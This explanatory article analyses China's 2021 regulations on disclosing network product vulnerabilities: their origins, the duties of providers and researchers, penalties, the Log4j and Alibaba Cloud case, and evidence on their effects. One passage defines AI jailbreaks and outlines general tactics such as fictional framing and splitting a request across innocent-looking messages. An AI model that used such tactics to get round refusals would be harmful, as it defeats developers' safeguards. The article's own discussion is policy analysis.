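# China's 2021 vulnerability disclosure regulations and the reporting of AI model flaws

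## How software flaws are disclosed, and why China wrote its own rules

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (often shortened to RMSV in English) set out what people must and must not do when they find a security flaw in hardware or software. Three government bodies issued them in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. Suppliers must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, whether or not a fix exists. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before the fix is out, and they may not share details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

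The regulations predate ChatGPT by more than a year, and they use the vocabulary of ordinary software. Since then, people have become familiar with a different kind of flaw, in which certain inputs get an AI model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. It is unclear whether the regulations cover such flaws, or whether rules of this kind would suit them. Both questions depend on how disclosure works for ordinary software, where the customs are older and better understood.

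### Vulnerabilities, fixes and deadlines

A software vulnerability is a defect in code or configuration that an attacker can use to break a system's security. For example, if a website sends whatever a visitor types into its search box straight to the database, a visitor who types a database command instead of a search term may be able to read other customers' records. Some definitions are wider. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and software makers, reproduces wording from the US standards agency NIST under which a weakness in "system security procedures" or "internal controls" also counts.

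The usual remedy is a fix, or patch, which is a corrected version of the code that users then have to install. A vulnerability that an attacker learns of before a fix exists is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to prepare. To convince a company that a flaw is real, the finder often writes a proof of concept, which is code or an input that shows the flaw can be exploited, but it can also save an attacker most of the work of exploiting it.

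A person who finds a flaw in somebody else's product can publish it at once, which warns users but also helps attackers, or tell nobody, which leaves the flaw open to whoever finds it next. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the provider first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces the practice back to the 1990s and notes that some of the companies that now champion it were once openly hostile to outside finders. In its guide, CERT/CC describes the aim as "reducing adversary advantage" while the fix is under way.

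The deadline gives the finder leverage, and the best-known one belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws, including in other companies' products. From 2021 the team gave a company 90 days to produce a fix. If the fix came in time, the team held back the details for another 30 days so that users could install it. That scheme ended on 13 November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains the new policy, under which Project Zero publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been fixed. The window shrinks to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google-wide policy, which has a seven-day limit according to *90+30 policy*, Project Zero's page for the older scheme.

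Other organisations set different deadlines. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch, though it allows exceptions. HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for bug reports, had a final limit of 180 days in its public programmes when Scott and colleagues wrote. The AI developer Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The limit for flaws under attack stays at seven days.

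Both companies give AI as the reason for hurrying. Silvanovich argues that language models make an attacker more likely to find the same bug during the waiting period, and that attackers can now work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost immediately. Her team finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic also reports that separate parties rediscover the same bugs more often than before. Neither company publishes a rediscovery rate, so it is hard to tell how quickly secrecy is becoming less reliable. But if flaws stay secret for less time than they used to, every rule that depends on secrecy, whether Google's or a government's, becomes less effective.

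These deadlines are voluntary and don't oblige a company to fix anything. They limit how long the finder will keep the flaw secret. Because the company knows when the flaw will become public, it has a strong interest in being ready by then.

Jailbreaks pose a similar dilemma for AI models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help or content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone might wrap a request for dangerous instructions in a piece of fiction or spread it over a series of innocent-looking messages. There may be no defective code involved, and whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability is a separate question. Reporting one is still useful because a developer can't train against a trick it has never heard of, the same trick may work on a competitor's model, and other people will probably find it too. Publishing a jailbreak is riskier in one respect than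 publishing a software flaw, because anyone who reads the exact wording can usually try it. The deadlines above don't settle how to handle this. Anthropic's, for instance, cover bugs in other people's software, not jailbreaks of its own models.

### Chinese teams leave the foreign contests

In the 2010s, a good deal of disclosure happened at public contests. Pwn2Own, an annual contest in Vancouver, pays teams to break into widely used software. In 2018 the prizes ranged from $15,000 to $150,000 per discovery, according to CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*, and the flaws usually went to the companies whose products the teams had broken into, as in other forms of coordinated disclosure.

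Chinese teams came to dominate the contest. In 2014 one Chinese group, Keen Team, won 13% of the prize money, and in 2017 seven Chinese teams won 79%, according to a study by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich cited by the trade publication Dark Reading. The organisers introduced an overall title, "Master of Pwn", in 2016, and one of them told Insurance Journal (2025) that Chinese companies won it every time until they stopped attending.

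In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the billionaire founder of the security company Qihoo 360, criticised Chinese researchers for taking their discoveries to contests abroad. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), quotes him as calling vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Zhou was not a minister, although he sat on a political advisory body. His company's hackers were among that year's top performers at Pwn2Own, so envy is unlikely to have been his motive.

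By the following March, the Chinese teams were no longer competing. Cary and Del Rosso write that in 2017 the Ministry of Public Security prohibited experts from travelling to foreign contests, but reporting from the time is vaguer about what happened. According to the South China Morning Post's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don’t help others*, one of the teams, Beijing Chaitin Technology, said the government had told it at the end of 2017 not to take part. The contest's organiser, the security company Trend Micro, blamed "regulatory changes in some countries", and its spokesperson confirmed to CyberScoop that this meant China. CyberScoop also contacted ten Chinese researchers, and most of the few who answered declined to comment. The order of events makes it plausible that Zhou's remarks led to the instruction, but no official seems to have said so.

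A written rule followed in the summer. On 5 June 2018 the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission and the Ministry of Public Security signed a notice on hacking contests, and it is milder than a ban. In the translation published as CSET's *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*, people who work on major state or military security projects must report to the police if they compete abroad. (CSET's introduction describes this as police approval, but the clause itself speaks only of reporting, and so does the other English version, by Creemers and Triolo (2018), in *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)*.) Two further clauses look like a first sketch of what came in 2021:

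- If contestants find a flaw that may endanger national security or the public interest, the police and other departments must hear of it promptly, and so must the product's provider.
- Contestants abroad may not give foreign institutions or individuals sensitive information, including vulnerabilities, that may endanger China's security or the public interest.

Ordinary reports to foreign companies remained possible. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that researchers "could still report back/sell to vendors" even though they could no longer tell third parties. MERICS, a German research institute on China, gave the same account. The 2021 regulations set nearly the same limit, since a product's provider is the only recipient abroad who may be told of an unpublished flaw.

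Observers disagreed about how sinister the withdrawal was. Wei Xingguo, chief technology officer of the Chinese security firm MoreSec, compared it to American export controls on security algorithms and told the South China Morning Post that "loopholes are munitions". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US think tank, thought that keeping the talent at home would make China better at attack. MERICS suggested that if skilled people stop examining Western software, fewer of its bugs come to light, and espionage against its users gets easier. These are all guesses about motive, but they share with Zhou's remark the premise that knowledge of a flaw is valuable to the state until the flaw is fixed. China started its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, in 2018.

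### The 2019 draft and the industry's reply

Contests uncover only a small share of the world's vulnerabilities. Companies find many flaws in their own products, and outsiders report many more to them directly. As Cary and Del Rosso point out, the Chinese government had no right to be told about any of these and received only what people chose to send it.

MIIT published a draft rule on 18 June 2019 and gave the public a month to comment. The draft, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in full, required companies to release a patch or other preventive measure within 90 days for a flaw in a product and within 10 days for a flaw in an online service or system. If users or technical partners had to act, the company had five days to warn them and report the flaw to MIIT. Outside researchers could not publish anything about a flaw until the company had released a patch or other preventive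 measure. They also could not exaggerate a flaw's dangers or publish tools for exploiting it. Article 10 encouraged them to upload their findings to China's two existing national databases.

Foreign industry objected most to the repair deadlines. In the *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019), the Brussels trade association DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories argued that the time needed for a fix varies too much to set a fixed number of days. A flaw in a chip can involve the chip's maker, computer manufacturers, operating system developers and cloud companies, all of whom have to test the fix before anyone ships it. Products also contain components from other suppliers, who in turn use components from others. They added that a uniform deadline would push companies to fix flaws in the order they arrived instead of starting with the most dangerous.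 They also pointed out that the relevant international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, recommend no timeframes.

The associations also wanted researchers to remain free to publish a flaw if the company did not fix it in reasonable time, because the prospect of publication can speed up the fix. They argued that only the parties needed for the repair should know about an unfixed flaw, since each additional recipient could leak it, and that national databases should be told afterwards. The objection about databases was partly misdirected, because the associations wrote as if Article 10 would force finders to report to them, whereas in DigiChina's translation it only encourages finders to do so. Their comments on Article 3 did not address the compulsory report to MIIT. Foreign critics have worried about that requirement more than any other part of the scheme since 2021, and the argument about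 leaks applies fully to it.

The July 2021 text requires providers to arrange a fix promptly but sets no deadline in days. The industry therefore got what it wanted on its main point, whether or not the letter was the reason. The limits on researchers stayed, with a narrow exception for early publication if the researcher coordinates it with the provider and the authorities. The deadline for reporting flaws to the state fell from five days to two, and the duty to report no longer depends on whether users have to do anything. The ban on telling foreigners about flaws is not in the 2019 draft, so the drafters either took it from the contest notice or arrived at the same idea again. The scope narrowed in one respect. The draft covered flaws in "products, services, and systems", but the final rules concern network products, which matters for AI models available only as an online service.

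Google limits the finder's silence to 90 days, after which the flaw becomes public. The 2019 draft instead applied a 90-day limit to the company's repair time, and the finder had to keep quiet until a remedy appeared, however late. The 2021 text drops the limit on repair time without adding one on the finder's silence. Its only remaining deadline in days is for the provider's report to the government.

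Scott and colleagues, relying on press reports, date the first public version of the reporting duty to July 2020, but the MIIT draft included one a year earlier. Chinese researchers and their employers may therefore have begun to adjust before 2020, and a comparison starting that year would miss those early effects.

### The agencies and their databases

Three bodies issued the 2021 regulations together. MIIT regulates telecommunications and the software and electronics industries. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including online content, data and security. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, including those who investigate computer crime.

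Reports of flaws can end up in several state databases. The NVDB, MIIT's platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities, receives the reports that the regulations require. The CNVD collects voluntary reports and belongs to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, which uses it to give network defenders early warning. The CNNVD belongs to a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

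## What the regulations require of providers, operators and researchers

The 2021 regulations have sixteen articles, and their requirements depend on a person's or company's role. Providers make or supply network products. Network operators own or manage networks, or provide services over them. Separate rules apply to people who look for, collect or publish security flaws. Much of the confusion in English-language coverage comes from applying one group's duties to another.

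The regulations are still in force. Digital Policy Alert's tracker page, *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, lists them as such, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a practice guide to Chinese law, includes them.

The regulations implement the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, and the amended version has been in force since 1 January 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Under Article 24 of the amended law, a provider that discovers a vulnerability must remedy it immediately, inform users promptly and report to the authorities "in accordance with regulations". The original law imposed the same duty under a different article number. On paper, providers therefore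 already had to report vulnerabilities to the government before 2021, and Cary and Del Rosso overstate slightly when they write that the government had no right to such reports. The 2021 regulations specified who must receive the report and set a deadline for it.

The full text of the regulations in an appendix to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* was translated with Google Translate, and a few clauses are garbled. *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* by 段 and 解 (Duan and Xie in English), published by the Chinese law firm Han Kun in 2021, includes a table of duties that stays close to the official wording. The two versions agree on most points, and where they differ, the Chinese version is more reliable.

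### Who counts as a provider or an operator

Article 2 covers hardware and software and does not exempt small companies or free products. The Cybersecurity Law defines a network as a system of computers or other terminals that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. Most devices with a chip and an internet connection probably qualify as network products.

The category of network operator is broader still. The law firm Garrigues notes in *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* that most companies fall into it. A company can also have several roles. One that sells accounting software is the provider of that software and the operator of its own office network, and if its security staff examine other companies' products, the rules for finders apply to that work.

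The rules for providers and operators apply "within" the People's Republic. CSET's translators explain that the Chinese term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which are covered by the term for "overseas". A researcher in Shenzhen who emails a colleague at a Hong Kong university is therefore sending information overseas.

Online services are harder to classify. The Cybersecurity Law's reporting duty covers "products and services", but the provider's duties in the 2021 regulations cover only products. If a flaw exists only in software on a company's own servers, the company looks more like an operator, which must repair the flaw but has no two-day deadline for reporting it. The company may still have to report the flaw to the authorities under the general wording of Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law.

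### What a provider must do

Article 5 requires providers, operators and vulnerability-collection platforms to have a working channel for receiving vulnerability reports, and to keep a log of the vulnerability information they receive for at least six months. For example, if a stranger emails a Shenzhen company to say that anyone can log in to its home routers without a password, the company must have a channel for that message and keep a record of it.

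Article 7 then sets out what the company has to do about the flaw:

1. It immediately checks whether the flaw is real and assesses how much harm it could do and how widely. If the fault lies in a component from another supplier, it must notify that supplier immediately.
2. Within two days it sends a report to MIIT's platform, the NVDB. The report gives the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and scope.
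3. It arranges a fix promptly. If users have to install something, the company tells those who may be affected about the risk and the remedy, and gives them technical support. These users include manufacturers that have built the product into their own.

Under the *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (translated by Mok, 2021), a company's duties begin on "discovering or being informed of" a flaw, so an email from a stranger is enough. A router maker, for example, has to report a flaw whether or not anyone is attacking its routers. Article 7 doesn't require a proof of concept, but a description of the flaw's technical characteristics could show a skilled reader where to look.

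The rule about components can turn one flaw into many reports. If the login fault sits in a small program that another Chinese company supplies to ten router makers, the first router maker tells the supplier and reports its own product to MIIT. The supplier then has two days to report as well. When it warns the other nine router makers, each learns that its own product has a flaw and has the same duty to report, so MIIT could receive eleven reports. The router maker must notify even a foreign supplier at once, since the article makes no exception for suppliers abroad.

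Article 7 also encourages providers to pay people who find and report flaws in their products.

### Where the report goes next

The NVDB forwards each report at the same time to the police's National Network and Information Security Information Notification Center and to CNCERT/CC. Article 3 more broadly requires the "relevant competent departments" to share vulnerability information in real time and to assess major risks jointly, but it doesn't list those departments. Neither provision names the Ministry of State Security (MSS), although Atlantic Council research describes vulnerability sharing with one of its offices.

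Chinese law limits what officials may do with the reports. Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, departments may use information they obtain through cybersecurity protection work only to safeguard cybersecurity. The law defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks running reliably and to prevent attacks on them, so using a reported flaw to break into a foreign company would be hard to reconcile with Article 32. However, the only penalty Article 74 sets for using the information for another purpose is disciplinary action against the officials responsible. The law also requires network operators to assist the police and the national security agencies in their lawful work. Article 32 matters, but only evidence about officials' conduct can show whether they follow it.

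### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a flaw's report to the state and the release of a fix. If a provider learns of the flaw on day 0, reports it on day 2 and releases a fix on day T, the window is T − 2 days. A fix that takes 9 days leaves a window of 7 days, and one that takes 90 days leaves a window of 88. If the provider can release a fix within the first two days, there need not be a window.

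The window between report and fix depends much more on the repair time than on the reporting deadline. If the government gave companies ten days to report instead of two, the window for the nine-day fix would disappear, but the window for the 90-day fix would still be 80 days. Flaws that several companies have to fix together, like the chip flaws in DIGITALEUROPE's letter, probably have the longest windows.

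T − 2 assumes that the company takes the full two days to report the flaw. A company that reports on the day it learns of the flaw gives the state all T days. The formula also counts only the days before the fix is released, although many users take weeks to install a fix. They remain vulnerable until they do, but the state's head start shrinks because outsiders can study the fix too.

Officials could use a window of 88 days to warn hospitals and power companies to disconnect the affected equipment, or to pass details of the flaw to people who attack foreign networks. The length of the window alone doesn't show how they use it. Early and complete reports help with both uses.

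### What operators must do

Article 8 requires a network operator that discovers or learns of a flaw in its network, information systems or equipment to immediately take measures to verify it and to complete the repair promptly. The operator does not have to tell MIIT, and the article sets no two-day limit.

The table by Duan and Xie lists the two-day report only among the provider's duties. If a hospital finds that its routers let anyone log in, it has to secure its network, but it is the router company that has to report the flaw once it hears about it. Press coverage can give the impression that the duty is broader. CyberScoop, for example, described a rule under which Chinese companies must report vulnerabilities within two days of discovering them. Since most companies are operators, that rule would cover nearly all of them.

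Operators may still have to contact the authorities under Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires them to report incidents that endanger cybersecurity. For example, a hospital must report an intrusion if someone used a flaw to get into its network, but this article doesn't require it to report a flaw that no one has exploited.

### Collecting and reporting flaws

Article 4 does not appear to ban all collection, sale or publication of information about vulnerabilities, since that would make every conference talk in China on a security flaw illegal. Shortly after the rules came out, however, Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, quoted it as such a ban, and The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* presented it the same way.

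These accounts omit the word "illegally" (非法), which qualifies all three verbs in the Chinese. The rest of the regulations would make little sense without it, because Article 9 sets conditions for publishing flaws, Article 10 provides for platforms that collect them, and Article 7 encourages companies to pay for them. Article 4 does not define illegal collection or sale, so a researcher has to work out what these mean from the other articles and other laws.

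Article 4 also prohibits knowingly providing technical support, advertising or payment services to people who use flaws to endanger network security. The knowledge requirement is in the Chinese text but missing from the machine translation. It protects, for example, a payment company that doesn't know what its customer is selling.

The duty to report belongs to providers, so Schneier was also wrong to write that "anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government". Article 6 encourages other people to notify the provider, and Article 10 encourages them to notify the state. Duan and Xie list both as things the government encourages, separately from legal duties. An independent researcher who finds the router flaw may report it to the company, to a state database, to both or to neither.

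The government can learn of a flaw even if the researcher doesn't report it to officials. If the researcher tells a Chinese router company, for example, the company has two days to tell MIIT. The government doesn't learn of the flaw if the researcher tells no one or tells only a foreign provider that the regulations don't cover.

Article 10 lists four places where anyone who finds a flaw may report it: the NVDB, the police notification centre, CNCERT/CC, and the vulnerability database of the China Information Security Evaluation Center. That last database, the CNNVD, belongs to the MSS. The regulations therefore encourage researchers to send flaws directly to an MSS database, even though the MSS is not on the list of bodies that receive the compulsory reports.

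Anyone who sets up a platform to collect flaws in network products must register it with MIIT. The ministry informs the police and the Cyberspace Administration and publishes a list of registered platforms. Under Article 11, organisations that discover or collect flaws must take internal measures to prevent leaks.

### The limits on publication

Article 9 starts from the principle that publication should be necessary, truthful, objective and useful for preventing security risks. It then sets more specific limits:

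- Nobody may publish a flaw before the provider has made a remedy available, except through the procedure for early release.
- Nobody may publish the details of flaws in the networks, information systems and equipment that operators are using.
- Finders may not deliberately exaggerate a flaw's dangers or use it for malicious hype, fraud or extortion.
- They may not publish or supply programs and tools made specifically for exploiting flaws to endanger network security.
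- When they publish a flaw, they must publish a remedy or preventive measure with it.
- During major events held by the state, they need the consent of the Ministry of Public Security to publish at all.

A researcher who thinks users need a warning before the fix is ready must discuss it with the provider and report to both MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then arrange an assessment. In the machine translation, the ministries publish the flaw afterwards. The Chinese text is less clear about who publishes, but either way the researcher can't publish alone. This removes most of the leverage that a deadline gives a researcher under coordinated disclosure.

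The clause on systems in use may be stricter than the one on timing, because it has no end date. Once a router company has released its fix, a researcher may describe the flaw in the product. But if the flaw was in one bank's website, the clause has no exception for publishing the details after the bank has repaired it. It seems reasonable to argue that the flawed version is then no longer "in use", but a cautious researcher might not want to rely on that interpretation.

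It is also unclear how the ban on tools applies to proofs of concept. As worded, it covers tools made specifically to exploit flaws in order to endanger network security. A short script that helps administrators test their own routers has a different purpose, but an attacker could also use it. The ban still applies after a fix comes out, so ordinary technical write-ups remain subject to this uncertainty long after the flaw has become public.

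The article does not list the major events or set a maximum duration for them. The ban on unapproved publication also applies to flaws that already have a fix, so it could delay a warning to users who haven't installed the fix.

### What researchers may tell people abroad

The last specific limit in Article 9 bars finders from providing unpublished vulnerability information to overseas organisations or individuals "other than network product providers". On this point, Schneier correctly wrote that researchers could still tell the companies that make the products, even those outside China.

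A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American company's phone may therefore write to that company without first getting MIIT's permission or informing the ministry. She may not send the details to CERT/CC in Pittsburgh for it to pass on, or to a foreign broker, a friend at a university in Singapore, or a foreign contest organiser that isn't the provider. The clause no longer applies once the information is public.

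The clause almost certainly covers private messages, even though its article opens by referring to the release of information to the public. Its verb is "provide" (提供) rather than "publish" (发布), and it would have hardly any use if it applied only to public releases, since information that is already public is outside its scope. Duan and Xie list it as a separate duty in their table.

A more practical difficulty with shared components is that the clause doesn't say whether the exception covers only the provider whose code is at fault. If an open-source library used in hundreds of products has a flaw, the library's developers are plainly the right people to tell. But the makers of those products are also network product providers, and their products have the flaw too. Under a narrow reading, the researcher would tell only the library's developers and leave them to warn everyone else.

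Reporting a flaw to an open-source project can amount to publishing it, because some projects handle bugs on public web pages. A researcher who used one of those pages before a fix existed would break the rule on timing, even while obeying the rule on disclosure to foreigners. A private message to the project's security contact avoids the problem.

### Penalties

The 2021 regulations do not specify penalty amounts. They refer to penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, and the 2025 amendment raised many of these. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some legislators, government departments and members of the public had asked for stronger penalties, and the revised law separates ordinary from serious violations.

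The table compares the maximum fines for organisations in 2021, according to Duan and Xie, with those in CSET's translation of the current law. Amounts are in renminbi (RMB), and 10 million RMB is about $1.5 million at CSET's exchange rate.

| Violation | Maximum in 2021 | Current maximum without severe consequences | Current maximum for exceptionally severe consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider fails to remedy or report a flaw | 500,000 | 500,000 | 10 million |
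| Ordinary network operator fails to deal with a flaw | 100,000 | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Someone breaks the rules on publishing flaws | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Organisation endangers cybersecurity or supplies attack tools | 1 million | 1 million | No separate tier |

The largest fines apply to disasters, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Severe consequences, such as a large data leak, carry fines of 500,000 to 2 million RMB. A provider that only misses the two-day deadline first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem. It pays a fine if it refuses to comply or if its failure harms cybersecurity. The manager directly responsible can also be fined, normally 10,000 to 100,000 RMB.

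Someone who breaks the publication rules can now receive a fine along with the first warning. In serious cases the authorities may also close a website or revoke a business licence. A person who attacks networks or supplies tools for attacking them faces up to 15 days in detention, even if the conduct does not amount to a crime. They also face a ban from key cybersecurity jobs, which lasts five years, or for life after a criminal conviction.

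The penalty for a private email to a foreigner is less obvious. Article 14 of the regulations covers unlawful collecting and publishing, and the matching article of the law covers releasing information to the public. Duan and Xie apply the same penalties to all the limits in Article 9. A regulator would probably do the same, but the statutory wording is a poor match for an unpublished message.

The amendment also changed the article numbers. The 2021 regulations cite Article 59 of the law for penalties on operators and Article 63 for penalties on attackers. In the current version, Article 59 covers emergencies and industrial accidents, and Article 63 covers selling uncertified equipment. The penalties are now in Articles 61 and 66. It would be odd if renumbering had cancelled them, so the old references are best read as references to the new articles.

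### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known test of these rules came less than three months after they took effect. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in its program Log4j. Other software uses Log4j, which is free, to record its activity. *Apache Log4j bug*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that the program was in so many products that some experts considered the flaw the most severe cybersecurity threat ever by number of devices affected.

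Someone posted details on a Chinese blog on 8 December, and Apache released a patch on 10 December, according to The Hacker News (2021). ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, citing Reuters, says that MIIT learned of the flaw from a third party on 9 December. Later that month, the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information.

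The patch came out 16 days after Chen's email. If Alibaba had reported the flaw to MIIT on day 2, the ministry would have known about it for 14 days before the patch, instead of about one.

Alibaba did not break the 2021 regulations, because it had found a flaw in someone else's product. Article 6 encouraged it to tell Apache, and the clause on foreigners allowed it to do so. Article 10 only encouraged it to tell the government. The South China Morning Post also described the new rules as encouraging companies to notify the government first. Alibaba owns the newspaper, so its account of the case should be treated with caution, but the text does encourage notification, though it doesn't put the government ahead of the provider. Infosecurity Magazine instead cited the rule that flaws must reach the authorities within two days. That rule would apply to Apache if it were in China, but not to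 Alibaba as the finder.

A better argument against Alibaba is that it may well have supplied a product that contained Log4j, since the program was so common. It would then also have been the provider of a flawed product, and Article 7 would have required it to notify Apache immediately, which it did, and to report its own product to MIIT within two days of learning that the product was affected. If Alibaba used Log4j only in systems it ran itself, it was an operator and had no two-day deadline. MIIT published no statement on its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered either possibility.

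MIIT most likely suspended the partnership to enforce its expectations of a member of its platform, whether or not it also believed that Alibaba had broken the law. According to Silicon UK's *China Government Suspends Partnership With Alibaba Over Log4j*, the complaint was that Alibaba had "failed to effectively support the ministry's efforts" on threats and vulnerabilities, which is how one might criticize a disappointing partner. Suspension from a partnership is also not among the penalties that the regulations or the Cybersecurity Law provide for the violations in question.

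That distinction may not have mattered much to other companies. Membership amounted to official recognition of a firm's security skills, so losing it could hurt business. The South China Morning Post reported in a follow-up that Alibaba Cloud promised to improve its compliance. *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who called the case a warning to other technology companies. A company that reads this coverage could reasonably decide to report every serious flaw to MIIT, including those the regulations only encourage it to report.

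The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board later examined the episode and concluded that the Chinese government could use the regulations to get early access to new vulnerabilities and exploit them. But the board found no evidence that anyone had exploited the Log4j flaw before it became public, as CyberScoop reported. This case is poor evidence that the Chinese government uses the regulations this way, because it apparently learned of the flaw so late.

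### What remains unclear

The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* describes the ambiguity of the regulations as "seemingly purposeful". Vague rules do give officials more discretion, though a text this short could easily be vague without anyone having planned it. Several of the open questions affect how much providers have to report:

- **Severity.** The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021) described the reporting duty as one for companies with critical flaws. Article 7 has no such threshold. Read literally, it covers a trivial bug in a light bulb as well as a hole in a banking system. It is unclear whether MIIT really wants all of them, or what a company may safely leave out.
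- **The start of the two days.** The clause with the deadline doesn't state when the period begins. The obvious answer is when the provider learns of the flaw. But the report must describe the flaw's characteristics, harm and scope, which the company may not know until it has finished checking. If the period starts only after verification, the provider could have considerably longer.
- **Open-source projects.** The definition of a provider doesn't require a sale. A volunteer in Hangzhou who maintains a free program could therefore have the same two-day duty as a large company, although a regulator might decide that a volunteer isn't a provider in the intended sense.

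The two-day reporting deadline is especially awkward for multinational companies because it isn't clear when it starts. Suppose an American company sells its software in China through a subsidiary, and engineers at its headquarters find a flaw that affects customers everywhere. If the provider "within" China is the subsidiary, the two days might start only when the subsidiary learns of the flaw, and headquarters would have a reason not to tell its Chinese staff until the fix was ready. If the whole group counts as the provider because it supplies the Chinese market, headquarters would have to report within two days of its own discovery, and MIIT would learn of unpatched flaws in software that governments and businesses use worldwide. The wording of Article 2 fits the first interpretation somewhat better but doesn't exclude the second.

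## What happened to research, publication and state access after 2021

Critics of the 2021 regulations expected that Chinese researchers would report fewer flaws to foreign companies, that less information about flaws would become public, and that government hackers would learn of flaws before anyone had fixed them. The evidence for each harm comes from different records, so a reader can accept one and doubt the others, although English-language accounts often treat the three as a single harm.

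### Reports to foreign companies

The regulations still let researchers report flaws to foreign providers, so a decline in those reports would have to come from caution. After the Alibaba case, for example, a researcher might have decided that reporting bugs to foreign providers was not worth the trouble.

Scott and colleagues looked for such a decline in the credits that software companies publish. When a company fixes a flaw, its notice often names whoever reported it. They gathered these notices from five companies, worked out where each credited organisation was based, and counted the credits by month. They then looked for a drop at three dates: July 2020, when they say the reporting duty first became public; July 2021, when the regulations came out; and September 2021, when the regulations took effect.

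| Company | Entries | Chinese credits |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change at any of the three dates |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | Steep fall in July 2020 |
| Red Hat (open-source software) | 3,307 | No fall at the three dates, but a steep one in April 2017 |
| VMware (software for running virtual computers) | 1,363 | No significant change at any of the three dates |
| F5 (network equipment) | 335 | None to study |

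At Microsoft, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level, while total credits rose. Scott and colleagues used CausalImpact, a statistical tool from Google, to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The tool models how Chinese credits moved with everyone else's before a chosen date and projects that relationship forward. It predicted about 27 Chinese credits a month after July 2020. The actual average was just under 11, which is 61% lower, with a 95% interval from 37% to 86%.

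The model can show that something changed in July 2020, but not what caused the change. A good candidate is the US Commerce Department's decision on 5 June 2020 to put Qihoo 360, Zhou Hongyi's company, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the firms it names. Qihoo's teams sent Microsoft 691 reports before July 2020, out of 1,090 from all Chinese companies, and 11 afterwards.

Other Chinese companies changed their reporting at different times. Baidu and Alibaba had mostly stopped by early 2019. Tencent kept reporting for some months after July 2020, then reported less. Two smaller security firms, DBAPP and Venustech, more than doubled their reports. If fear of the coming reporting duty had caused the drop, these firms would probably have reacted at about the same time. Scott and colleagues conclude that the US listing caused most of the drop.

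They also checked whether Microsoft had stopped paying for the kind of flaw that Qihoo found. Microsoft cut some rewards that year, but the July cut came ten days after Qihoo's credits collapsed, and other companies kept reporting the same kind of flaw.

Credits can also misrepresent how many reports a company received. As Chinese credits fell, entries that named only an individual, an organisation of unknown nationality or nobody at all rose by a similar amount. Scott and colleagues suggest that Microsoft was working through a backlog of Qihoo's older reports without naming Qihoo. Alternatively, some Chinese researchers may have kept reporting but asked for anonymity, in which case the real fall in reporting was smaller than the fall in credits.

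Timing is a bigger limitation. The monthly average and the total in the Microsoft model imply that it covers 20 months from July 2020, so only about six come after the regulations took effect. A flaw reported in September 2021 might not have appeared in a notice until months later. The study is therefore much better evidence about 2020 than about the period under the regulations, and its null results for Apple and VMware don't rule out a slow decline. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that an effect could show up later. They describe the model as a proof of concept because it uses one predictor, while the tool's developers recommend at least five. Overall, they find that national rules can reduce the supply of research, but that the effect is smaller and less consistent than one might expect.

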